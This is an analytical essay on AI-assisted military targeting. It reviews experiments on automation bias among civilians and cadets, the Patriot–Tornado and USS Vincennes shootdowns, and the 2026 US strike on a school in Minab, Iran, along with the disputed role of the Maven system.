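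In practice, the limit has to be somewhat below full capacity, because targets arrive at irregular intervals and some take much longer to check than others. In a standard queueing model of the 20 reviewers, with random arrivals and checks that average two hours, a target waits about half an hour for a reviewer if 90 arrive each day. If 99 arrive, the average wait eventually rises to more than nine working hours, even though the team can complete 100 checks a day. Keeping the queue short on busy days therefore requires enough reviewers that some will be idle at quieter times.

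An army that counts idle staff as waste will be tempted to remove them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure to cut the time or people needed for complex judgements as a risk, along with less time spent cross-checking information. Maven's best-known result was also a saving in staff, with 20 people doing the work of 2,000. The Army could have kept a few hundred of those people solely to look for mistakes.

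A small team could use its time better by sorting targets by difficulty. With 1,000 recommendations a day, reviewers could spend six minutes on each of the 900 that look easy, which takes 90 hours, and use the remaining 110 hours to give the other 100 just over an hour each. But it is hard to know which targets are easy. A reviewer can settle some apparently hard cases with one good photograph, such as a tank that the software can barely make out. A fixed building listed in the database with high confidence as part of a military base looks easy even if the listing is wrong, and the school in Minab would probably have been among the 900.

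## What operators do with a machine's warning

The harm from a rushed review depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer still catches. Operators may follow a wrong warning (automation bias) or reject a correct one (algorithm aversion). Researchers have measured both in simulated military tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In one pair of experiments, most people deferred to a robot whose advice was random. In another experiment, future army officers followed wrong advice less than one time in ten.

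### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 558 people through a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked beside a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 American adults did the same task online with the projected humanoid or one of two less human-looking machines.

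Each participant played 12 rounds. In each round, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence, received the robot's opinion, answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process images, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds regardless of the right answer. Participants did not learn during the game which answers were correct.

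When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. In rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy dropped from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. Some drop is expected if a robot objects at random. If people are right about 70 percent of the time, about 70 percent of its objections are wrong, so people who change their answer usually replace a right one with a wrong one.

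Accuracy fell less over the whole game, because the robot agreed with participants in the other half of the rounds and did not lower their accuracy there. If participants started out equally accurate in both sets of rounds, their overall accuracy fell to about 63 percent in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second, just above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The participants had some reason to defer to the robot, given what they knew. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their minds had been less sure than those who didn't. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Even a perfect robot would have disagreed with them in about four of the 12 rounds, so six disagreements were only weak evidence that this one was guessing.

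The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people would have trusted a human colleague who was guessing any less. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants deferred to the talking humanoid in 67.9 percent of disagreements and to a machine that used only a text box in 65.1 percent. That makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which has no face or voice.

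### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared human and AI advisers in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a few features of its shape. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten main rounds. In most of the main rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst offered an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could keep or change that answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

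Participants had 10 seconds to identify the aeroplane in the first five rounds and 7 seconds in the last five. Its features were partly or entirely obscured, more so in the later rounds. People changed their answers more often in these harder rounds, by about three or four percentage points. But hidden features would make anyone less sure, even with plenty of time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the shorter time limit. Finding out who lives in a building would also take longer than comparing a wing with a diagram, which can be done in ten seconds.

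Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The most persuasive adviser was a well-tested human. When advisers were still in training, participants followed the AI more often than the human, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished program to outperform a novice human.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They did so 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for people with almost no knowledge or experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

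A change of answer is not necessarily automation bias, because the new answer may be right. The participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can't do the task loses little by following advice, so a high rate of switching in this group is weak evidence of how trained analysts would behave.

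### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, a feature they needed was hidden.

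The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 percent. The civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 percent. The AI was right in about half of the rounds included in these totals, so it could not have misled anyone in those.

The researchers left those rounds out of a further regression, which also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The resulting rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The rates roughly doubled because the number of rounds roughly halved. Cadets made 20 mistakes in about 258 rounds, or just under 8 percent, and civilians made 143 in about 796, or 18 percent. The higher figures are more useful for targeting because they show how often someone followed the AI when it was wrong.

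These figures leave out some of the AI's mistakes that went uncorrected. If a cadet had already misidentified the aeroplane and the AI made the same mistake, the cadet kept the wrong answer, but the study did not count this as automation bias. In a targeting cell, an operator and an AI making the same mistake could put a civilian on the target list.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But they seem to have counted every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, which would include answers that were right from the start.

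The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. During practice they had identified 77 percent of the aeroplanes correctly. If they did as well here, about 200 of the 258 first answers were already right and about 60 needed correcting. The cadets accepted the correction in about half of those 60 cases. By this rough estimate, real aversion to the AI occurred in about 30 rounds, or 6 percent of the total. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

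The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in training. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results. That is plausible, but in their regression, a person's background in AI was not significantly linked to the chance of following wrong advice. The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets volunteered at the request of their course director, who offered a small amount of extra credit, and they may have paid closer attention than an online panel. They also scored higher in practice, 77 percent against the civilians' 52, though the regression adjusted for this.

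### Why one group gave way and the other held firm

Part of the difference between the drone and aircraft experiments comes from how the researchers counted changed answers. Holbrook and colleagues report how often people changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them. The overall switching rates in the aircraft studies also include the rounds in which the adviser agreed, which were about half of the total. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people switched in disagreements at about twice the reported rate.

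| Group and task | Changed their answer | Out of | Estimated rate when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, drone task | 58% | Disagreements | 58% |
| American adults online, drone task | 67% | Disagreements | 67% |
| Adults in nine countries, aircraft task | 23% | All rounds with advice | At most about 46% |
| Young civilians who had attended university, aircraft task | 23% | All rounds with advice | At most about 46% |
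| West Point cadets, aircraft task | 14% | All rounds with advice | At most about 28% |

The remaining gap probably has several causes. The drone task tested memory, and once the symbol had gone, looking at the photograph again could not recover it. In the easier aircraft rounds, the shape of the wings and tail was on the screen, so anyone who doubted the adviser could look again. The cadets were also better at their task than the civilians. Because the cadets never did the drone task, it is impossible to say how much of their resistance came from who they were and how much from having evidence to check.

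Another experiment with American cadets suggests that military training is not enough to keep people from being swayed by advice they cannot check. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a human or a robot assistant. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant first advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

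The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. Some cadets might have changed their minds only because they were asked again, since the study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice. Still, about half of these military trainees, who knew their adviser well, changed their minds about a question that no photograph could settle.

Targeting involves both kinds of question. A yellow box around a tank is like the easier aircraft rounds, because an analyst can check it against the picture. A high Lavender score is closer to the drone task, because an officer who sees only the name and the score has nothing to check them against. He will probably follow the machine unless he has time and other evidence. If so, automation bias should be worst where the targets are people and the software infers their status from data, which is also where a mistake is most likely to kill a civilian.

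### Accurate aids and frequent false alarms

The advice in all the aircraft and drone experiments was wrong half the time. A working targeting system should be right more often, which may make its remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 99 correct targets in a row has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often people would defer to a system that is usually right.

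An aid that raises many false alarms can instead make operators distrust it. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more distrustful of a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. In a military example, analysts in Somalia gave up on Maven for a time after many false detections.

Distrust by itself does not make a target list more accurate. Suppose 36 percent of a system's flags are correct, as in the earlier example of a million people, and a weary reviewer rejects half of all the flags without looking at them. The list then has about half as many civilians and half as many fighters, so about 36 percent of it is still correct. To raise that percentage, the reviewer has to reject wrong flags more often than correct ones, which takes evidence and time.

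A false alarm can teach an operator to be sceptical only if the operator finds out that it was false. Participants in the drone experiments weren't told when the robot was wrong, and they went on trusting it even though it was wrong half the time. An analyst who never learns what happened after a strike is in a similar position. The analysts in Somalia, by contrast, could compare Maven's boxes with the video.

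Time pressure should make both problems worse. Horowitz and Kahn draw on earlier research suggesting that time limits increase automation bias. With less time, a reviewer has to rely on a general belief about the machine, either that it is usually right or that it keeps raising false alarms. Their experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because of the hidden features. None of the experiments described here gave people the same evidence and varied only the time they had to examine it.

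### The pull towards acting

*Action bias* is the tendency to prefer doing something to waiting, especially under time pressure. It could lead an operator to order a strike based on a warning they don't fully believe. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, worry that it could also lead commanders to prefer systems with clear and dramatic results over others that would serve them better. The two philosophers did not test this argument.

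The drone experiments offer some evidence against a general bias towards killing. In both, participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and more reluctant to follow the robot's advice when it meant firing than when it meant holding fire. The instructions had told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to innocent deaths, so withdrawing was not a safe choice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad AI advice to do harm than by bad advice to refrain.

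This result is encouraging for supporters of human review, but it has limits. Just before they started, the participants had seen pictures of children and of the destruction left by a drone strike. Nobody pressed them to produce more targets, and they were in no danger from an enemy. An operator who believes a missile is coming towards him may see waiting as the more dangerous choice.

### The Tornado and the airliner

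Two military disasters show operators in that position. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming directly at them. They sent a signal asking the object to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired.

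The computer had wrongly identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and its settings made this error more likely. The criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, although the battery's crew only had to fear Iraq's. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower. The Tornado's identification system had probably lost power without warning the aircrew, and the battery had not loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's crew also could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area, because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

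The crew did what the army had trained them to do, so any automation bias they showed came partly from doctrine. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered how to recognise threats in general, but not how to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

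The other case, from 15 years earlier, is often described as the opposite. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

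The naval historian Samuel Cox gives a more complicated account in *The Fog of War* (2018). He writes that Aegis had picked up the Airbus's civilian transponder code and that its radar data showed the aircraft climbing. But an operator had also detected a military code, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the same airport, and wrongly linked it to the Airbus. The officer in charge of air defence accepted the link because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both codes. A sailor who checked the timetable did not find the flight, partly because it was 27 minutes late and the command centre was dark.

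The computer added to the confusion by giving the Airbus a new track number and reassigning the old one to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about the Airbus by its old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

A correct report might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the report of a descent came only after Rogers had permission to fire, and 20 to 30 seconds before he fired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe also argued that without the military code the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified, assumed hostile". Crowe was defending the crew, but if he was right, they presumed a threat because of the way the ship was operating, and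 the computer's data was not enough to change that.

The Vincennes was also in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the Navy's investigators blamed jitters brought on by that fight. The crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never been in real combat. This is a reason not to rely too much on exercises or on calm experiments with cadets.

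Another American ship, USS Sides, was nearby with a less advanced radar. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing steadily and emitting none of the signals a fighter would, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his.

The Patriot crew in Kuwait believed a wrong classification from their system, while the Vincennes crew believed they faced an attack even though their system's data contradicted it. Neither a rule to trust the machine more nor a rule to trust it less would have suited both cases. Both crews expected an attack and thought they had little time. Neither received the outside information that might have corrected them, which was the wider air picture from headquarters for the Patriot crew and a radio call from the Sides for the Vincennes.

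Neither system used modern machine learning, and both crews believed they were defending themselves against an imminent attack. The closest parallel in AI-assisted targeting is deciding whether to strike a mobile launcher that seems about to fire, rather than reviewing a list of buildings.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies tested serving targeteers, the people who select and check targets. Cadets are the nearest substitute, but most are in their late teens or early twenties and have never worked in a targeting cell. Experienced analysts may be better at spotting a bad recommendation, but they may also have stopped checking closely after seeing the system succeed so often.

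The workloads in these experiments were small. Cadets at West Point identified ten aeroplanes in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, whereas each reviewer in the earlier example of 20 reviewers and 1,000 recommendations would handle 50 a day. Mackworth found that attention fades over a long watch, and these experiments were too short to show whether cadets who resist bad advice at first still do so after many hours.

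Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments also gave an answer before they received any advice. In a targeting cell, the machine's answer usually comes first, as the yellow box on the screen or the name on the list. A reviewer who starts from that answer may never form an independent one. To reduce overtrust, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see AI advice. But their own participants had answered before seeing the advice, and most still changed their answers when the robot gave a different one.

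The studies barely cover errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't report it. The West Point experiment could not measure these errors because a round without advice ended after the first answer. In targeting, they could be as deadly as false alarms. A reviewer who relies on software to mark schools and hospitals may not look for one that is missing from the map.

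The largest gap in the drone and aircraft experiments is the absence of rank, since no participant had to tell a superior that the machine was wrong or explain afterwards why a target had escaped. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study that did not involve AI, found that officer cadets who disobeyed an order felt less responsible for the act than civilians did, even when they disobeyed to help someone. The researchers think disobedience may be a more complex decision for cadets. The study tested orders from a person, but a recommendation on a screen may feel like an order if the commander has made clear that he expects operators to approve it.

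Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A test of individual bias will not detect an organisation's mistake, such as army procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues therefore propose experiments on whole teams. Each team would need at least one senior officer who wants more targets and a junior officer who has found a reason to reject the next one.

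## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war against Iran, US cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. An American intelligence analyst had noticed years earlier that the building was a school, but it was still on the target list. Journalists and investigators have since worked out much of what went wrong in between, although the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

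### The attack and the death toll

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a timeline of the morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a teacher who survived remembered the first missile at about 11:16. Many children were still waiting for their parents when the school was hit.

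Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media gave higher figures of 168 and 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths from this strike and another in the city of Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Since 22 of them died in Lamerd, the mission's total for Minab also appears to be 156. Early counts were unreliable partly because about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first.

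President Donald Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The US military has since said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars, but it has not formally accepted responsibility.

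### A naval building that became a school

The school building once belonged to that base. A March Washington Post article, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, uses satellite images to date the separation. A wall had divided the school from the base since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. A Post reporter cited by Gizmodo observed that the school's colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

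American records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. One of the Post's sources thought either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the entry on the school building. Another source said the building had been identified as a factory and approved for attack. A third said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether anyone had confused the two. According to Gizmodo's summary of reporting by The New York Times, the DIA had labelled the school as a target and passed that label to Central Command.

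It is not certain when the building went on the target list. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site was not already on a list. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and another source did not know whether the school was among them. If it was, haste could explain why nobody checked it properly. If the entry was older, staff had about ten years to correct it before the war put them under pressure.

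A Bloomberg report makes it more likely that the strike relied on an outdated entry in the target database. By 27 June, Bloomberg had reported that an analyst studying possible targets noticed changes at the site, which the United States then considered military. According to Шафирко's (2026) summary of the report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, the analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to choose targets, so the information never reached commanders.

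The Decoder cites a similar account in the Los Angeles Times. A US official gave the AP a matching account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, which would be around 2019. The people who developed the target, however, did not know it was a school.

The analyst's slow work had already caught the error once, but nobody made sure that the target record was corrected. More time would not have helped the target developers find the analyst's note if they searched only the official database. They would have had to discover the school again. The lack of a warning in the database may even have discouraged them from trying, because an entry without one looks the same whether or not someone has checked it recently.

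### The last chances to catch it

The building was a deliberate target, the military's term for one that planners choose in advance. Former military leaders told the news site Semafor that human reviewers normally look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that it is legitimate (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). If they notice anything odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

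This is the stage where more time would most plausibly have helped. A reviewer who compared an image from 2013 with one from 2025 would have seen a new wall, new entrances and a play area. Public information also placed a school there, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But a reviewer with a single image and a database entry labelled "factory" might have seen nothing to question.

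Such a check does not take very long. If comparing images and searching public listings takes half an hour per target, ten analysts working ten-hour days could have checked all of the first day's targets in five days, before the war began.

The Israeli military said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets. By 11 March, their air campaigns had hit about 8,900 targets in total. Even 9,000 hours would average about an hour per target for everything from finding the site to calculating its coordinates. The planners may have spent longer on each target in the original list, since some of the 8,900 were probably found after the fighting began.

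Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that the speed and scale of the campaign may have left older targets without updated vetting. Another thought the number of targets moving through the database could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at Central Command. These are informed guesses, and none of the sources claimed to know that an analyst had skipped the check on this building for lack of time.

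Software could also have made the check faster. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can, and that an internet search alone might have prevented the disaster. This is a fair point about the business listings, which a program could search for every target on the list in a few minutes, but it is less convincing for satellite images. Most sites gain a wall, a shed or a car park over ten years, so a program that looked for changes would mark a large share of the list, and people would still have to work out which changes mattered.

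### Fewer people to look for civilians

The Pentagon had a small office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff might have checked where civilians were in Minab. Congress ordered its creation in late 2022, and Pete Hegseth cut it sharply after he became defence secretary. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the military's no-strike lists.

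A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The connection is plausible, because adding the school to a no-strike list could have stopped the attack even if the target database still listed it as a factory. But Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he worked there, before the cuts. The office would also have had to check Minab, among all the towns in Iran, before the war. Its absence removed one chance to catch the error, but it is impossible to say how likely the office would have been to catch it.

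The lawyers and commanders who approve targets were the last people who could have stopped the strike. A three-star officer usually gives the approval, according to the Post, but it is not publicly known who approved this target. Military experts told Albergotti that the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

More time at this point would probably have achieved little unless it was spent on new evidence. A lawyer whose file describes a factory inside a Revolutionary Guard compound will see a military objective after five minutes, and probably still after an hour. To catch the error, the lawyer would have to ask how old the information was and refuse to proceed until someone found a recent picture. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That assurance meant little in Minab, because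 the people making the decision had the wrong description of the building.

### Changing accounts of AI's role

People suspected AI almost immediately because the Pentagon was known to be using Maven in the campaign. The Post, citing more than a dozen anonymous people in the United States and Israel, reported that Maven had proposed and ranked targets, but its report concerned the campaign as a whole. The former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI had anything to do with the strike on the school.

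A week later, on 18 March, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed humans rather than AI. They said human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. They also said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades.

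This account explains well how the school came to be on the list, and the later discovery of the analyst's note supports it. It doesn't establish what happened to the entry afterwards. Maven could have taken an old human mistake and presented it as a current recommendation. Even if people were to blame for the original record, Maven, or the way staff used it, could still be to blame for what came next.

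In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation that attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on artificial intelligence as contributing causes. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline presents AI as the main cause, although it is only one of four in the text. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a separate summary on a Ukrainian news site, also names Maven alongside old data and satellite images.

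These officials had taken part in the inquiry, so they were closer to the evidence than Semafor's sources. But they were describing a failure of their own institution, and some may have had reason to prefer one explanation to another. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the review itself gives to AI until the Pentagon publishes it.

"Overreliance" could mean that staff assumed a building displayed in Maven had been checked recently, or that they accepted its place in the ranking without opening the intelligence behind it. It could also mean that an image-recognition model labelled the building as military and nobody questioned the label. The error would have originated in Maven only in the third case; in the first two, Maven would have passed on a human error. The emphasis on outdated intelligence fits the first two better.

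Passing on an error can still do harm, because an officer who finds the same building in the DIA's database and on Maven's screen may think that two sources agree when Maven has only copied the database. The experiments with drones and aircraft did not test this form of automation bias, because their participants knew that the adviser's opinion was separate from their own.

Maven's speed may have contributed too. According to Albergotti, it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Whether the slower process would have saved the school depends on how analysts used to spend that time. Some might have noticed the playground if they had to open recent images of each building, but they would still have copied the wrong record if they spent the time copying coordinates and matching targets with munitions. Erfan writes that the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts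 hours, but doesn't specify which work.

The military may not be able to answer all of this itself. In March a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. The spokesperson was responding to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent into a different strike. If Maven keeps no record of which recommendations led to which strikes, investigators have to rely largely on what the staff remember.

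### War crimes findings and an unpublished inquiry

The UN mission's report, published on 17 September, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The findings are not binding. The mission based them on satellite images, videos, documents and interviews with 73 people about events in Iran. It had no help from the United States, which did not respond to its requests in June.

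The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the missile had not strayed from a target on the base. Amnesty International reached a similar conclusion from evidence that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The UN mission found that US forces aimed at the school building, but it did not find that they knew children were inside. It described their state of mind as recklessness and said they had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). *UN Report*, an article for Antiwar.com by Anzalone (2026), states that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which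 is easy to misread as a finding that US forces knew children were there.

That claim is hard to support if the target developers had no idea that the building was a school, but it could still be true. Someone who knows that a target list contains many old entries, and that the no-strike list is out of date, also knows that some of the targeted buildings have probably changed hands. If he orders an attack without checking, he knowingly takes a risk, even though he doesn't know which building is the mistake. To establish that a particular officer thought this way, a court would need internal messages and testimony that the mission did not have.

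The mission blamed the United States for failing to update its targeting databases and failing to confirm that the building was a military objective. Those duties would have been the same if staff had drawn up the target list by hand, so the finding does not depend on what Maven did.

The Pentagon's preliminary investigation had pointed to US responsibility by 11 March, and the Pentagon then raised the inquiry to a higher level. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. Hegseth had said only that the report would come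 out "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon had published no findings by late October.

After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Minab inquiry is more complicated, because the error may have passed through several agencies over many years. That might justify a longer investigation, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not release what it had already established, such as whose missile hit the school.

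### Stale data more than a suspicious machine

The Minab strike is weak evidence that AI systems over-identify threats. That explanation would require a model to have examined the school and wrongly scored it as military. According to the accounts published so far, people classed the building as military when it belonged to the base, and the label remained after that changed. Raising a classifier's threshold would not have removed the school from the target list.

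The critics' point about institutions is stronger. Once the building was in the database, the military treated it as a target until someone proved otherwise, which reverses the legal presumption that a school is civilian when there is doubt. An analyst found evidence that it was not a target, but the military kept treating it as one because the evidence never reached the people who could have changed the entry. Officers can also fail to doubt a target because nobody has shown them a reason to.

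The case gives some support to the worry about speed. Preparing so many targets for the opening of a war left less time to re-examine each old entry, and the Post's sources thought this might have mattered. But the error survived for years when nobody was rushing, and because the building could not move, commanders did not have to attack it that morning. Any shortage of time came from the size and timing of the campaign commanders chose.

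It is hard to judge from one school how common such errors were. If one in 1,000 of the campaign's roughly 13,000 targets had a record as wrong as this one, there would have been about 13 such strikes. Reporters and investigators spent months on Minab because so many children died there. A wrong record that led to the bombing of an empty clinic, or a house with one family inside, might never have been discovered.

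## Whether AI targeting leads to more strikes and civilian deaths

The Minab strike shows how one error got through, but a single case can't show whether AI makes a whole air campaign deadlier. That depends on two numbers:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

Critics of AI targeting worry mostly that it will increase the number of strikes, while its defenders promise that it will reduce civilian deaths per strike. Both could be right about the same war, and total civilian deaths can still rise if the number of strikes grows enough.

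### When the list of targets runs out

An air force needs aircraft, munitions, permission to attack and targets that someone has found and verified. Whichever is scarcest limits how much it can bomb. Sometimes targets are scarcest, as they were for Israel three weeks into the 2014 war in Gaza. An air force short of targets has to slow down while analysts find more, or bomb targets of little military value.

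Software that keeps recommending targets removes this limit, but the later targets tend to be less valuable. Analysts usually know about headquarters and large depots first, and a longer list adds junior fighters and their homes. The law should partly offset this, because a less valuable target justifies fewer civilian deaths, so commanders should reject more strikes as the list grows. The reported Israeli allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant suggests that commanders don't always do this.

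Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, points to a gap in the law. Commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time, so 1,000 strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. That is true of any large campaign, but large campaigns are easier to run when targets take little effort to find. Hehir, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, notes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, more than in the first six months of bombing the Islamic State. AI can explain only part of that difference, because American planners had been listing Iran's bases, air defences and arms factories for decades, and the Islamic State had far fewer fixed sites.

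More recommendations lead to more strikes only if a shortage of targets was limiting strikes. In Ukraine in 2022, American staff using Maven passed Ukraine 70 targets on some days and 267 on their busiest, according to Kraus, but Ukraine could hit them more easily after Washington supplied HIMARS rocket launchers. Until then, a shortage of suitable weapons had probably partly limited strikes.

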